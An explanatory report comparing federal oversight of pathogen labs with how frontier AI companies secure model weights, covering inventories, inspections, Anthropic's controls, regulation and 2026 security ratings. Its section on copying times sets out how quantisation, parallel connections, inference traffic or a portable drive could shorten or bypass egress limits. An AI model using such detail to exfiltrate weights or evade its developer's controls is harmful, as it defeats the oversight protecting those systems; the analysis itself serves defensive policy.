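GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) could not determine how often labs had failed to kill a pathogen completely between 2003 and 2015. The regulator, the Federal Select Agent Program, initially identified 10 incidents. GAO found 11 more, so the program had missed more than half of the known cases.

The main reason was that the form labs had to use to report releases of select agents did not ask whether incomplete killing was the cause, so an official who wanted the total could not simply search for it. GAO (2016) added in testimony to Congress that labs only had to report incidents with certain pathogens, so failures with other microbes might leave no federal record. Even a complete list of incidents would be a poor guide to the scale of the problem, because a single faulty process like Dugway's can produce hundreds of shipments.

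The program didn't know how often labs failed to kill pathogens or why, so it had difficulty writing guidance to prevent these failures. Labs disagreed about what counted as a validated method, and researchers applied different levels of rigour. The program also enforced its rules unevenly. It referred some of these incidents to investigators but not two that happened in 2014 at HHS, the CDC's parent department, and it had no written criteria for deciding which to refer. GAO recommended that HHS and the Department of Agriculture revise the forms, define inactivation consistently, improve the guidance and set criteria for enforcement, and both departments agreed.

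### Smallpox in a shared cold room

On 1 July 2014 a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) researcher found 12 old boxes holding 327 vials in a cold room on the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland. The FDA had leased the building from NIH for many years, and its staff were clearing it out for a move, according to Bernard's *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel*, which presents the findings of a panel that NIH set up. Six vials had the label "variola", the smallpox virus, and tests confirmed that they contained it. Some of the virus was still alive. Other labels read dengue, influenza and Q fever, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smallpox find was among hundreds of other long-lost vials, FDA says* (2014).

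Smallpox is now under some of the strictest security rules of any pathogen. According to the FDA's own review, these vials had been in cardboard boxes in the back left corner of the room. The glass was intact and heat-sealed, so biosafety had held up rather well, but biosecurity had failed completely because nobody knew the vials were there and so nobody was guarding them.

The NIH panel found that neither agency had a policy making one person fully responsible for the room and its contents, according to The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems*. In a shared room, each scientist can look after their own boxes and assume unfamiliar ones belong to somebody else. When the owner retires, the boxes stay, because throwing them out is risky for a colleague who doesn't know what they are, and leaving them takes no effort until the building closes.

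The FDA called the oversight "unacceptable" and said it would search all its shared cold storage. In August 2014, the White House urged every federal agency with select agents to pause and take stock of its labs. In March 2016, another GAO report of the same title compared the written policies of the eight departments and 15 agencies that ran high-containment labs with six elements GAO considered essential, including inventory control. Five departments and nine agencies had policies that lacked at least one element, and three departments and five agencies had no policy.

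### The 2009 stocktake at Fort Detrick

No one was responsible for the FDA's vials anymore. USAMRIID, the institute where Bruce Ivins worked, had a database of about 66,000 items, but the way it checked them was flawed.

After the FBI named Ivins as the anthrax mailer, the Army tightened security at its five chemical and biological research centres, partly by introducing spot checks. In January 2009 inspectors opened a box that the database listed as holding 16 samples of Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus, which can cause brain inflammation, and counted 20, according to CBS News. The institute's commander, John Skvorak, suspended most work with select agents and ordered a search of all 335 freezers and refrigerators. He told staff that the probability of more unlisted vials was "high" (Katsnelson, 2009, *Security woes halt Army research*).

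*Inventory Uncovers 9,200 More Pathogens* (Hernandez, 2009) reports that the search lasted from 4 February to 27 May and found 9,220 samples that were not in the database, about one for every seven listed. Most of the unlisted samples were stocks that departed researchers had left behind since 1943, according to news coverage quoted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Extra Germs and Toxins Found*. The vials were tiny, and clumps of ice could cover them. Officials quoted in Meyer's *The Potentially Deadly Annual Inventory* said that staff had moved vials from freezer to freezer over the years. They also said that the institute destroyed about half of what it found and catalogued the samples worth keeping.

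The Federation of American Scientists' *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research* reports that USAMRIID officials considered a count satisfactory if they found every item on the list, while the Army wanted every item in the freezers to be on the list. USAMRIID's check could reveal missing items but not the unrecorded ones that the Army's check would catch.

| What has happened | Look for each listed item | Look up each item found |
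|---|---|---|
| A listed vial has gone | Detects it | Misses it |
| An unlisted vial is in the freezer | Misses it | Detects it |
| An unlisted vial has gone | Misses it | Misses it |
| Someone has taken a drop from a listed vial and put it back | Misses it | Misses it |

Before the search, someone could have stolen all 9,220 unlisted samples and the institute could still have passed its own audit. The search therefore made future thefts of those samples detectable, but it could not reveal whether anything had been stolen earlier.

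An apparent loss can also be a recording error. Three vials of the same encephalitis virus had been missing since 2008, and Army investigators concluded that someone had probably used them up without entering it in the database. The poor records made that explanation plausible, but they also meant that nobody could rule out theft.

Searching freezers is slow, which helps explain why a lab would prefer to work from its inventory list. USAMRIID searched an average of three freezers a day for 16 weeks. It takes less work to find stocks before their owner leaves. The rules now require an audit at that point, but it will find forgotten vials only if someone looks beyond the departing scientist's list. Similarly, a company that tracks copies of model weights only when staff register them will miss the unregistered copies.

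### Lab equipment sold as surplus

Labs also discard equipment. Federal agencies offer what they no longer need through the General Services Administration (GSA), which transfers it to other agencies or auctions it to the public. In February 2024, Republican leaders of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked GAO to examine the risks, and GAO released its audit, *Public Health Preparedness*, on 1 October 2026.

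GAO examined equipment sales by HHS and the Department of Agriculture in fiscal years 2022 to 2025. It compared the equipment with the Commerce Control List, which covers goods that need a licence for export to certain countries. It also consulted experts, visited a federal lab that was closing and used undercover buyers.

The two departments had sold 1,316 pieces of lab equipment. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* found that nine were on the control list, all freeze dryers or mass spectrometers. A freeze dryer can turn a culture of microbes into a stable powder, and a mass spectrometer identifies substances by the mass of their molecules. Both have many ordinary uses. The buyers were people and companies in the United States and Canada, and some appeared to be resellers.

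The departments did not tell GSA that the nine items were on the list, although federal regulations required them to. HHS's policy did not mention this requirement, and GSA's property system had no field for the information. A buyer might therefore export a controlled machine without knowing that it needed a licence.

Neither department had assessed whether its surplus equipment could help someone make a weapon or contain sensitive information. GAO attributed this partly to the departments' focus on decontamination. They had considered the biosafety question of whether a machine could infect its next owner, but not who that owner might be. Staff in a surplus office can check for a decontamination certificate but may not know how a freeze dryer could be misused, and the scientists who would know have usually finished with the machine by then. Retired disks at AI companies pose a similar risk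 because they may also contain sensitive information.

CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to 'severe bioterrorism threat'* reports that GAO investigators used fictitious identities, one of them a nonprofit organisation, to acquire four pieces of equipment that experts said could pose a biosecurity risk. GAO meant these purchases as an illustration, so they show that a buyer with a false identity can succeed, but not how often.

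The "severe bioterrorism threat" in that headline is the committee's phrase. Brett Guthrie, its Republican chairman, said that surplus equipment "could supercharge nefarious plots". The findings are more modest. Nine items are 0.7% of those sold, GAO wrote that few of the sales involved export-controlled equipment, and neither GAO nor the committee reported that anyone had misused a machine. A freeze dryer is also useless as a weapon without a pathogen and the skill to grow it. But the control list may understate the risk. Most of the experts named 16 other types of equipment that could be dangerous but are not on the list, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Watchdog Report Requested by E&C Leaders Finds Disposal of High-Risk Laboratory Equipment*.

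GAO had exposed much the same weakness at the Pentagon in 2003. It set up a fictitious company and bought surplus biological equipment and protective clothing over the internet for "pennies on the dollar", as quoted in *Pentagon Sold Bio Lab Gear Online* (2003). The Pentagon required a certificate stating how the buyer would use the goods. It approved the one GAO's fictitious company submitted, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. As with Dugway's death certificates, people relied on the form even though it did not establish that its contents were true. GAO also found that real buyers had resold such equipment to places including Malaysia, Egypt and Dubai, some of it for onward shipment.

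In 2026 GAO made four recommendations:

- GSA should create a standard way to flag equipment on the control list, such as a dedicated field in its system.
- HHS should require its staff to identify such equipment before disposal.
- HHS should regularly assess the biosecurity risks of disposal and work with GSA to reduce them.
- The Department of Agriculture should do the same.

All three agencies generally agreed, and the committee said HHS had already begun to act. The new field is the easiest of these changes to make, but it would not flag any of the 16 unlisted types, and staff could still leave it blank. Protecting those machines depends on the risk assessments and on whether the departments involve people who know what the equipment can do.

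## What inspections of pathogen labs found and missed

Federal regulators already oversaw several of these labs when their security failed. The CDC had registered both BSL-4 labs with weak perimeters, and Dugway was registered while it shipped live anthrax. The Federal Select Agent Program inspects every lab on its register, so its record is a good guide to what routine inspection catches. However, the program covers only listed agents, which don't include every dangerous microbe. No overarching federal law sets enforceable penalties for lab biosafety and biosecurity beyond the program's own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024).

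### How an inspection runs

The program inspects a lab before registering it and again before each renewal, usually every three years. According to GAO, a simple lab may get one or two inspectors for a day, while a large one may get ten for a couple of weeks. Inspectors use checklists based on the regulations. They visit every registered lab and storage area, watch and interview staff, count vials against the inventory, and read the security plan and training records. On the last day they tell the lab what they found.

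Between renewals, the program makes at least one shorter visit to verify compliance, and it aims to inspect BSL-4 labs every year. In February 2017 it decided to make all verification visits unannounced, but two years later its inspectors emailed Fort Detrick the evening before an inspection that was supposed to be a surprise.

Labs receive a written report after each inspection. In 2016 the CDC took up to 224 business days to issue one. In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final reports, taking an average of 19 business days for each, and a government shutdown caused nearly all the late reports.

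### Severity grades and sanctions

Inspectors call each breach of the rules a departure and grade its severity. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* defines three grades. The examples below are the ones most relevant to theft.

| Grade | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | An immediate threat, or a sign that the whole system needs improvement | Someone without clearance had access to an agent; the inventory is too inaccurate to tell whether anything is missing; a Tier 1 lab lacks its three barriers |
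| Moderate | A potential threat that will probably get worse if the lab does not correct it | An intruder could get through a false ceiling without special tools; nobody audited the stock when a lead scientist left; the lab skipped its yearly internal inspection |
| Low | No immediate threat, but below good practice | The list of cleared staff is out of date; the lab held no yearly drill; its internal inspection covered only biosafety |

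A departure's grade depends partly on whether it has come close to causing harm. An outdated list of cleared staff is a low departure and often a clerical error. But the same error can leave a former employee with access, which is a serious departure once inspectors have evidence of it.

A lab normally has 30 days to correct its departures. If it can't, it may volunteer for a corrective action plan with a longer timetable, and the program monitors its progress. Stronger measures are available:

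- An immediate action order stops one activity, one scientist's work or the use of one area.
- A suspension stops all work with select agents, though the lab may keep them in secure storage.
- A revocation ends the registration.

The program can also refer a case for fines of up to $500,000 per violation for a lab and $250,000 for an employee, or refer suspected crimes to the FBI.

The program seldom uses its strongest measures. GAO counted ten labs whose registrations it suspended or revoked between 2003 and 2016. One of the ten was federal, which is roughly what even treatment would produce, since federal labs make up only about 13% of the register. But no federal lab had ever paid a fine. The health department's inspector general had decided not to fine federal labs, reasoning that the government would only be paying itself and that corrective action plans work better.

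### What labs missed when they inspected themselves

Because full federal inspections may be three years apart, the rules require each lab to inspect itself every year. HHS OIG's *Entities Generally Met Federal Select Agent Program Internal Inspection Requirements* (2018) examined how well this worked between 2013 and 2015. Investigators surveyed 21 labs and 24 of the CDC's inspectors. They chose the labs deliberately rather than at random, so the results apply only to those labs.

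Eighteen of the 21 said they had inspected every area in all three years. One of the other three had made no internal inspections because its Responsible Official "did not understand" the job. Federal inspectors found 55 departures there in a single visit. Another had inspected only its storage room in 2013 and missed two labs where staff used the agents. The third made no inspection in 2015 because of holiday scheduling.

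The inspectors were less satisfied than those totals suggest. Fifteen of the 24 said labs' internal inspections were not always thorough enough, and seven said the records were inadequate. Six said they often found problems that labs should already have found.

The investigators compared each lab's internal inspection with the federal one closest to it in time. An internal inspection should cover ten parts of the rules. On average, federal inspectors found departures from the rules in five of those parts, while the labs found them in about one. Federal inspectors cited nearly all the labs over security, but only three labs had noticed a security problem themselves. The comparison is slightly unfair to six labs that inspected themselves after the federal visit, because they might already have corrected the problems by then.

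Some inspectors blamed the limits of "self-policing", since staff may not want to report bad news about their own lab. Others thought labs treated internal inspections as paperwork. The regulator was also at fault, because its guidance never clearly stated which of the 22 sections of the rules an internal inspection had to cover. Officials meant to require ten, but the regulator's website had checklists for only eight of them, and no lab's records covered all ten. The CDC agreed to clarify the requirement and improve training.

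### GAO's 2017 review of the program

In October 2017, after consulting a panel of 18 experts, GAO reported on the federal inspection program. Two criticisms especially relevant to security were that the program was not independent of some of the labs it inspected and that its inspections might not focus on the greatest risks.

The CDC and APHIS run the program, and both own registered labs. They had agreed to lead inspections of each other's labs, with APHIS leading those at CDC labs from 2012. CDC inspectors still joined those inspections because they knew more about human pathogens. In March 2015 they agreed that the CDC would lead inspections of all labs owned by the Department of Agriculture, APHIS's parent. APHIS then led at least three of those inspections itself, and its officials told GAO they had overlooked the change.

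Program officials saw advantages in staying inside the two agencies, such as easy access to scientists who understand unfamiliar equipment. The program's offices were mostly outside the chain of command of the labs they inspected. Great Britain goes further in separating inspectors from lab owners. Its Health and Safety Executive, which oversees lab safety, is not part of any agency that owns the labs, and a counter-terrorism office oversees security.

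The experts and some labs complained that inspectors spent too long on trivial checks, such as confirming that "Rob" in one record was "Robert" in another. They also objected to the hours spent counting vials, since a count does not reveal a missing droplet. APHIS officials answered that the program's mandate was to focus on security. They added that inspectors can easily check that a door has a lock, but that it is harder to check whether staff carry out lab procedures safely.

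Both departments accepted GAO's 11 recommendations, and GAO has since marked them all as implemented. In December 2017 the program adopted a procedure to check before each visit that neither agency leads an inspection of its own labs. An outside review in 2019 suggested eight more ways to protect the program's independence. By September 2020 the program was scheduling inspections using two scores, one based on what a lab holds and its size, and the other on its past compliance.

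These changes do not fully address the criticism. The program is still part of the two agencies. GAO had asked it to identify the riskiest activities, but the scores rank labs. The compliance score also depends on what earlier inspections found, so a lab will look safe if inspectors have never noticed its problems.

### Thefts, losses and releases

In 2024, the latest year with full annual figures (published in September 2025), the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered labs, eight of them with BSL-4 space, and 8,902 people with approved access. It carried out 196 inspections, started one corrective action plan, and suspended or revoked no registrations. One lab faced further investigation over its inventory and records.

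Labs must report thefts, losses and releases. A theft is an unauthorised removal of material, a loss is a failure to account for it, and a release is an exposure of staff or an escape from the main containment. In 2024 the program received no reports of theft, nine of losses and 273 of releases. None of the releases made anyone ill, and 190 of them came from unregistered labs, such as hospital labs that find a select agent in a patient's sample.

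The report lists 14 security matters that the program referred to the FBI, but it does not count security departures. Nine of the 14 were the losses, and two involved agents found outside registered space or not listed in the inventory. The other three were a trespasser who did not reach a registered area, a former employee associated with a loss, and a suspected phishing email.

The same pattern appears in older reports. In 2018 labs reported no thefts, eight losses and 193 releases, according to a CDC letter published by Judicial Watch. A 2012 study by Henkel, Miller and Weyant in *Applied Biosafety* counted 639 releases, few infections and no thefts in reports from 2004 to 2010, according to Cossins, in *Dude, Where's My SARS?*. CIDRAP's *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* quotes the biosafety specialist Joseph Kanabrocki, who wanted to separate staff exposures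 from other events because some exposures are bound to happen and, unlike a theft or loss, they are not uncontrolled. Separating them would also make the security figures easier to read, since the reports now count hundreds of splashes and needle pricks together with a handful of missing vials.

### What does a count of zero thefts prove?

Program officials told GAO in 2017 that labs had reported no thefts since reporting began in 2003. Separately, many of GAO's experts pointed to recent biosafety incidents and questioned whether the program should still focus on security.

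A count of zero limits how common reported thefts can be. Suppose each lab has the same chance *p* of reporting a theft in a year, independently of the others. The chance of no reports in *n* lab-years is then (1 − *p*)^*n*, which equals 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. If the true rate were any higher, a record with no thefts would have been less than 5% likely.

The register held 276 labs in December 2016. If it held about that many throughout the 14 years from 2003 to 2016, *n* is 14 × 276, or about 3,900.

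| Period with no reported theft | Lab-years (*n*) | Upper limit per lab-year (3/*n*) | Upper limit across all labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 alone | 230 | 1.3% | 3 a year |
| 2003 to 2016 | About 3,900 | 0.08% | About one every five years |

Fourteen years without a reported theft are fairly reassuring about thefts that labs notice and report, though a single such year would prove little. The period excludes the most notorious case, the anthrax letters sent in 2001.

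The calculation covers only thefts that labs detect and report. If they detect and report a fraction *q* of thefts, the upper limit on the actual theft rate is 3/(*nq*). With the 14-year record, a detection rate of 10% would allow up to about two thefts a year across all labs, a rate of 1% would allow about 21, and a rate of zero would set no limit. These figures are upper limits, not estimates of how many thefts occurred.

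Nobody knows *q*, and it must vary with the method. A lab would probably notice a burglary but not a missing droplet.

Thefts could also be hidden among the losses, because a vial stolen from a lab with careless records would look much like a record-keeping error. The program attributed eight of the nine losses in 2024 to such errors, such as staff using up or destroying material without updating the inventory. In the ninth case, the lab later recovered the material. The record-keeping explanations are probably right in most cases, and the FBI receives every report of a loss.

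The CDC worried that a lab that reported no thefts, losses or releases for several years might be underreporting, and might be riskier than one that reported regularly, according to HHS OIG's *Entities' Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018).

### How the known failures came to light

The program's inspectors found only a few of the best-known failures. The table includes one case not described above, in which a private lab repeatedly sent a toxic form of ricin to a Department of Homeland Security training centre, starting in 2011.

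| Failure | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Anthrax in an unrestricted CDC hallway, 2014 | Program inspectors from the Department of Agriculture |
| Propped door and unsecured waste at Fort Detrick, 2019 | Program inspectors from the CDC |
| Weak perimeters at two BSL-4 labs, 2008 | GAO auditors |
| Unlisted vials at Fort Detrick, 2009 | An Army spot check |
| Unlatched doors in the CDC's Building 18, 2009–2010 | A CDC safety manager; journalists made it public in 2012 |
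| Live anthrax from Dugway, 2015 | A commercial lab that had received it |
| Toxic ricin, 2016 | The department that had received it |
| Smallpox vials at NIH, 2014 | Staff clearing a cold room |
| Undocumented tubes at Detroit airport, 2026 | Customs officers |
| Alleged free access at the Montana lab afterwards | An anonymous whistleblower |

The program's inspectors found two failures that someone walking through the building could see, but a walk-through would not have revealed the anthrax and ricin shipments. Dugway's paperwork would have looked in order to an inspector, and the program told GAO that labs were responsible for verifying procedures. The program now treats failure to follow a validated method of killing an agent as a serious departure, but inspectors still mainly check that a lab has done the validation.

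Inspectors can also see a weakness and accept it, as the CDC did with the two weak perimeters. A more thorough inspection under the same rules would not have changed the outcome there.

The table, however, exaggerates how much inspectors miss. The program does not publish the details of violations at individual labs, so a failure that an inspector finds and the lab corrects usually stays private, while a mistake that a customer or journalist discovers makes news. HHS OIG found that renewal inspections from 2013 to 2015 turned up a median of 13 departures each. Correcting some of these may have prevented thefts, but nobody can count how many.

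Staff often know about a problem before any inspector arrives, and two federal inspectors general run confidential systems for reporting concerns. Together, the two systems have received at most five reports a year since 2015, and only one in 2024. Almost 9,000 people are cleared to handle these agents, so it seems unlikely that so few had anything to report. Some probably told a manager instead, as the safety manager in Building 18 did. Others may not have known the systems existed or may have doubted that a report would stay confidential.

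## How frontier weights are protected in 2026

No regulator routinely inspects AI companies the way the Federal Select Agent Program inspects labs, so most public information about how these companies protect model weights comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a list of its main controls that is specific enough for readers to work out which thefts the controls would hinder.

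### Anthropic's ten controls

The list is in an appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). It covers the models that Anthropic protects at ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). ASL-3 is Anthropic's own category and differs from SL3 on RAND's scale.

An outside hacker who steals an Anthropic employee's password through a fake login page cannot log in with it alone, because staff use hardware security keys that work only with the genuine site. To guard against malware, employees' devices run only software that Anthropic has approved. Stealing the digital token that keeps an employee logged in should not work either, because Anthropic's systems reject requests for sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, and only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights. Privileged cloud accounts must also log in again every hour, so a stolen login soon expires.

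Anthropic also isolates its more sensitive environments from the rest of its network, so a hacker who gets past these defenses may still be unable to reach them. A second employee has to approve any request for access to weights. Cloud settings stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's perimeter, and egress limits slow large transfers out of sensitive environments. A central monitoring system collects logs and automatically searches them for anomalies.

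An employee with approved access would face fewer obstacles, because they already have a valid key, an approved laptop and a desk in an approved location, and can log in again every hour. The main remaining obstacles are the second approver, the storage restrictions, the egress limits and the monitoring.

The second approver may become careless if nearly every request is legitimate. Anthropic describes this problem in its coding tool, Claude Code, where users usually have to review any command that is not on their approved list before it runs. Anthropic found that this review appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. It thought the likely reason was that reviewers became less cautious because they almost never found anything malicious. People may take more care over access to weights, which is a rarer and more serious decision, but Anthropic gives no figure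 for how often an approver refuses a request.

### The attackers Anthropic does not plan to stop

Anthropic designed its ASL-3 controls to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. It puts three groups explicitly out of scope:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic;
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, which could build new attacks from zero-days (software flaws that the maker does not yet know about);
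- "sophisticated insiders".

Anthropic counts any insider as "sophisticated", regardless of skill, if they have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Under a similar definition, Bruce Ivins's access alone would have made him a sophisticated insider at Fort Detrick. The exclusion therefore covers the employees with the best opportunity to steal the weights.

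Anthropic kept the same scope in its second risk report, published in August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report again listed ten controls but blacked out its caveats on six, without identifying which six. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer could yet stop the excluded attackers. It expected the task to get harder, because it is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies and because models are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes comparatively more attractive as Anthropic closes off other ways of exploiting its models, such as training a rival model on Claude's answers.

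Stolen weights would also lack some of the safeguards on Anthropic's public models. In August, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos 5 to invited users because of its hacking ability, while anyone could use Claude Fable 5. The two had identical weights, but Fable 5 ran with more classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights could run them without the filters and would in effect have Mythos 5.

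Anthropic also had a somewhat more capable internal model than Mythos 5 that it did not plan to release. The blogger thezvi (2026) objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic was still taking only ASL-3 precautions, although the theft of this model would be "extremely bad".

Anthropic recommends stronger protection for the industry than it has achieved itself. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for managing catastrophic risks, recommends that developers protect weights against insiders, including the chief executive. The policy names RAND's SL4 as the standard, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic is open about the gap, but its recommendation is not binding.

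Anthropic has made some progress since February. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive that Anthropic began in early April. The company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

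Reducing standing access is useful, but it may not shrink the excluded group much. A researcher who loses standing access but can still request access remains a sophisticated insider under Anthropic's definition. But the researcher now has to ask a colleague, which creates a record.

### How long a thief would need to copy the weights

When Anthropic announced its egress limits, it said they could use the size of the weights "to create a security advantage", as quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering. The advantage is the time it takes to copy the weights out. If data can leave at *r* bits per second, copying a model with *N* parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at *b* bytes each, takes 8*Nb*/*r* seconds.

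A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Stealing it would take about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. AI companies rarely publish the size of their models, so the trillion is an assumption, though Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte".

A thief can also shrink the file before copying it. Developers often round each parameter to half a byte so that a model costs less to run, usually with only a modest loss of quality. Rounding the weights this way would cut the copying time by three quarters.

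| Total outbound rate | Two bytes per parameter (2 terabytes) | Half a byte per parameter (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

A bandwidth limit gives the security team more time to notice a theft, though it does not prevent one. At 10 megabits per second, a thief would have about 16% of the full-size file after three days and all of it after three weeks.

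The limit also has to apply to all connections combined. If each connection had its own 10-megabit limit, a thief who could open 20 of them would finish in about 22 hours.

Servers that answer customers are harder to limit because they must send data out constantly. Suppose a site produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each. Its legitimate traffic is then 32 megabits per second, and a lower limit would interrupt the service. A thief who could replace all of that traffic with weights would need less than six days, but customers would stop getting answers. Hiding the weights in 1% of the traffic would take about 19 months. At such a site, the company therefore has to check what the traffic contains as well as how much there is.

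Egress limits don't apply to someone who copies the weights to a portable drive. A good external drive can record about a gigabyte per second, so it could store a 2-terabyte copy in about 33 minutes. Encryption would not help if the machine decrypted the files for the person copying them. The value of an egress limit therefore depends on how well the company controls who can connect a device to its machines.

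### Cloud partners and the people who can touch the machines

Some of the buildings where Anthropic's models run belong to other companies. Its February report lists its main commercial models as available directly from Anthropic and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Cloud companies publish general descriptions of their physical security. Google, for example, describes six layers at its data centres, from the edge of the property to the room where staff destroy old disks. These descriptions resemble a lab's own security plan. Apparently no public audit compares AI data centres site by site, as GAO's did for the BSL-4 labs.

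Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider doesn't make clear whether it includes a cloud provider's staff. A data-centre technician may have physical access to a machine that processes weights but no permission to read them. A critic argued online that the definition's plain wording covers such technicians and the executives above them. If so, Anthropic would have excluded many people at companies that compete with it in AI.

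An Anthropic employee replied that he understood the term to mean people with authorised access to the weights, most of whom work at Anthropic. He believed the controls did protect the weights against partner staff with only physical access. But he could not explain the wording, even after asking colleagues, and said he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

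The critic thought this made matters worse for Anthropic, because if partner staff are in scope, Anthropic has to be able to stop them, and he doubted that it could. Anthropic's February report does not settle the question, because it still defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems.

The argument about wording stems from a technical disagreement over whether someone with physical access to a server can read what it is processing. Amazon says that its own staff, whatever their privileges, cannot access customers' data on its Nitro servers. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim.

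The critic answered that attackers have long broken into hardware they can physically handle. He thought a mildly sophisticated team with unlimited access to a typical rack could extract unencrypted weights. This is one person's estimate, and a technician on a supervised shift has far less access. But his general point is sound, because a server that nobody can log in to may still be vulnerable to someone who opens the case. *AI Security Priorities* gives a similar warning about processors that isolate memory in use.

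The select agent rules define access to include "the ability to gain possession" of an agent. By that standard, a technician who could extract the weights would have access to them, whether or not anyone had authorised it.

Some customers require stricter security. Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's models for national security work, runs on Amazon's clouds for secret and top secret material. All users need at least a Secret clearance and must work within an accredited network. The Defense Department similarly imposed its own physical security rules on one of the BSL-4 labs that GAO visited.

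### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not independently verify the report.

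Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has examined security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She called this well below the protection they needed against a state such as China. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) lists the improvements Rosen thought necessary: isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting employees' access. These measures could slow a company's work on new models, so it might fall behind if its competitors did not adopt them too. Rosen wanted the government to help by sharing classified threat assessments and specialist expertise.

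Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies' spending on cybersecurity did not match their warnings about AI risk. She said they could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

Anthropic disputed the account of the reviews and said RAND had conducted them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, because reviewers without access may miss strong controls that a company keeps secret or credit published controls that do not work.

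But Anthropic's public reports show that it does not claim to meet all of SL3. RAND's definition of SL3 includes protection against a single employee with access, while Anthropic treats insiders with access to its weight systems as out of scope. This supports a rating somewhat below SL3. The public evidence for OpenAI's rating is weaker because it comes mainly from Rosen and the two unnamed people.

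### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose

OpenAI said in June 2024 that access to research storage containing sensitive weights required approval from more than one person. The storage connected to OpenAI's systems through private links to reduce its exposure to the internet, and the research environment could send traffic only to approved internet addresses. These controls resemble several of Anthropic's, but the description is more than two years old, and OpenAI has since greatly expanded its computing capacity.

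Google DeepMind takes a different approach. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends a RAND level for each dangerous capability a model might acquire: SL2 for models that could substantially help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These are targets, so readers can't infer from them which level Google has reached. Google runs its own data centres, so it depends less on other companies' staff than Anthropic does. Faisal's and Mehta's accounts of the December ratings cover only OpenAI and Anthropic.

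### What the law requires and who checks

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give both the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, explains how a developer can comply. Signatories must specify which attackers they intend to stop, and the code expects these to include insiders. For weights that the developer has not openly released, the code also calls for:

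- a register of every device and location where the weights are stored;
- encryption in storage and in transit;
- restrictions on who can physically reach the machines, with inspections for unauthorised devices;
- background checks on people who could obtain the weights.

Like a lab's inventory, the register will miss any copy that nobody recorded.

Developers write their own documents under the code, just as labs write their own security plans. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has published an example framework based mainly on the code, with placeholder sections that two developers could fill in quite differently.

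California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against theft by insiders and outsiders. The act does not set a minimum level of security, so a developer can comply with a modest plan if it describes the plan accurately and carries it out.

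New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, follows a similar model and is due to take effect in January 2027.

| Rule | When a developer must report a theft of weights | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Within 5 days, for a serious breach | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
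| California's SB 53 | Within 15 days, if the theft results in death or injury | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation |

California's SB 53 imposes a much narrower reporting duty than the one for pathogen labs, which must report any theft immediately. A developer would have to report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if someone died or was injured as a result.

Regulators rely heavily on what the companies write. In August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to fine these developers. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, but it has no programme of regular site visits like the one for select agents. California's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, but only after learning of the violation.

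Private checks fill part of the gap. Anthropic says it has tried to align its security programme broadly with SOC 2 and ISO 27001, general standards that outside auditors use to assess companies' information security. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request an outside review of its risk reports, though thezvi noted that it did not do so for the August report.

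## Security failures recorded at AI companies

The public knows about security failures at AI companies mainly from leaked files, a criminal trial, the companies' own reports and outsiders who noticed problems. The table lists the best-documented cases. Only the first two exposed model weights.

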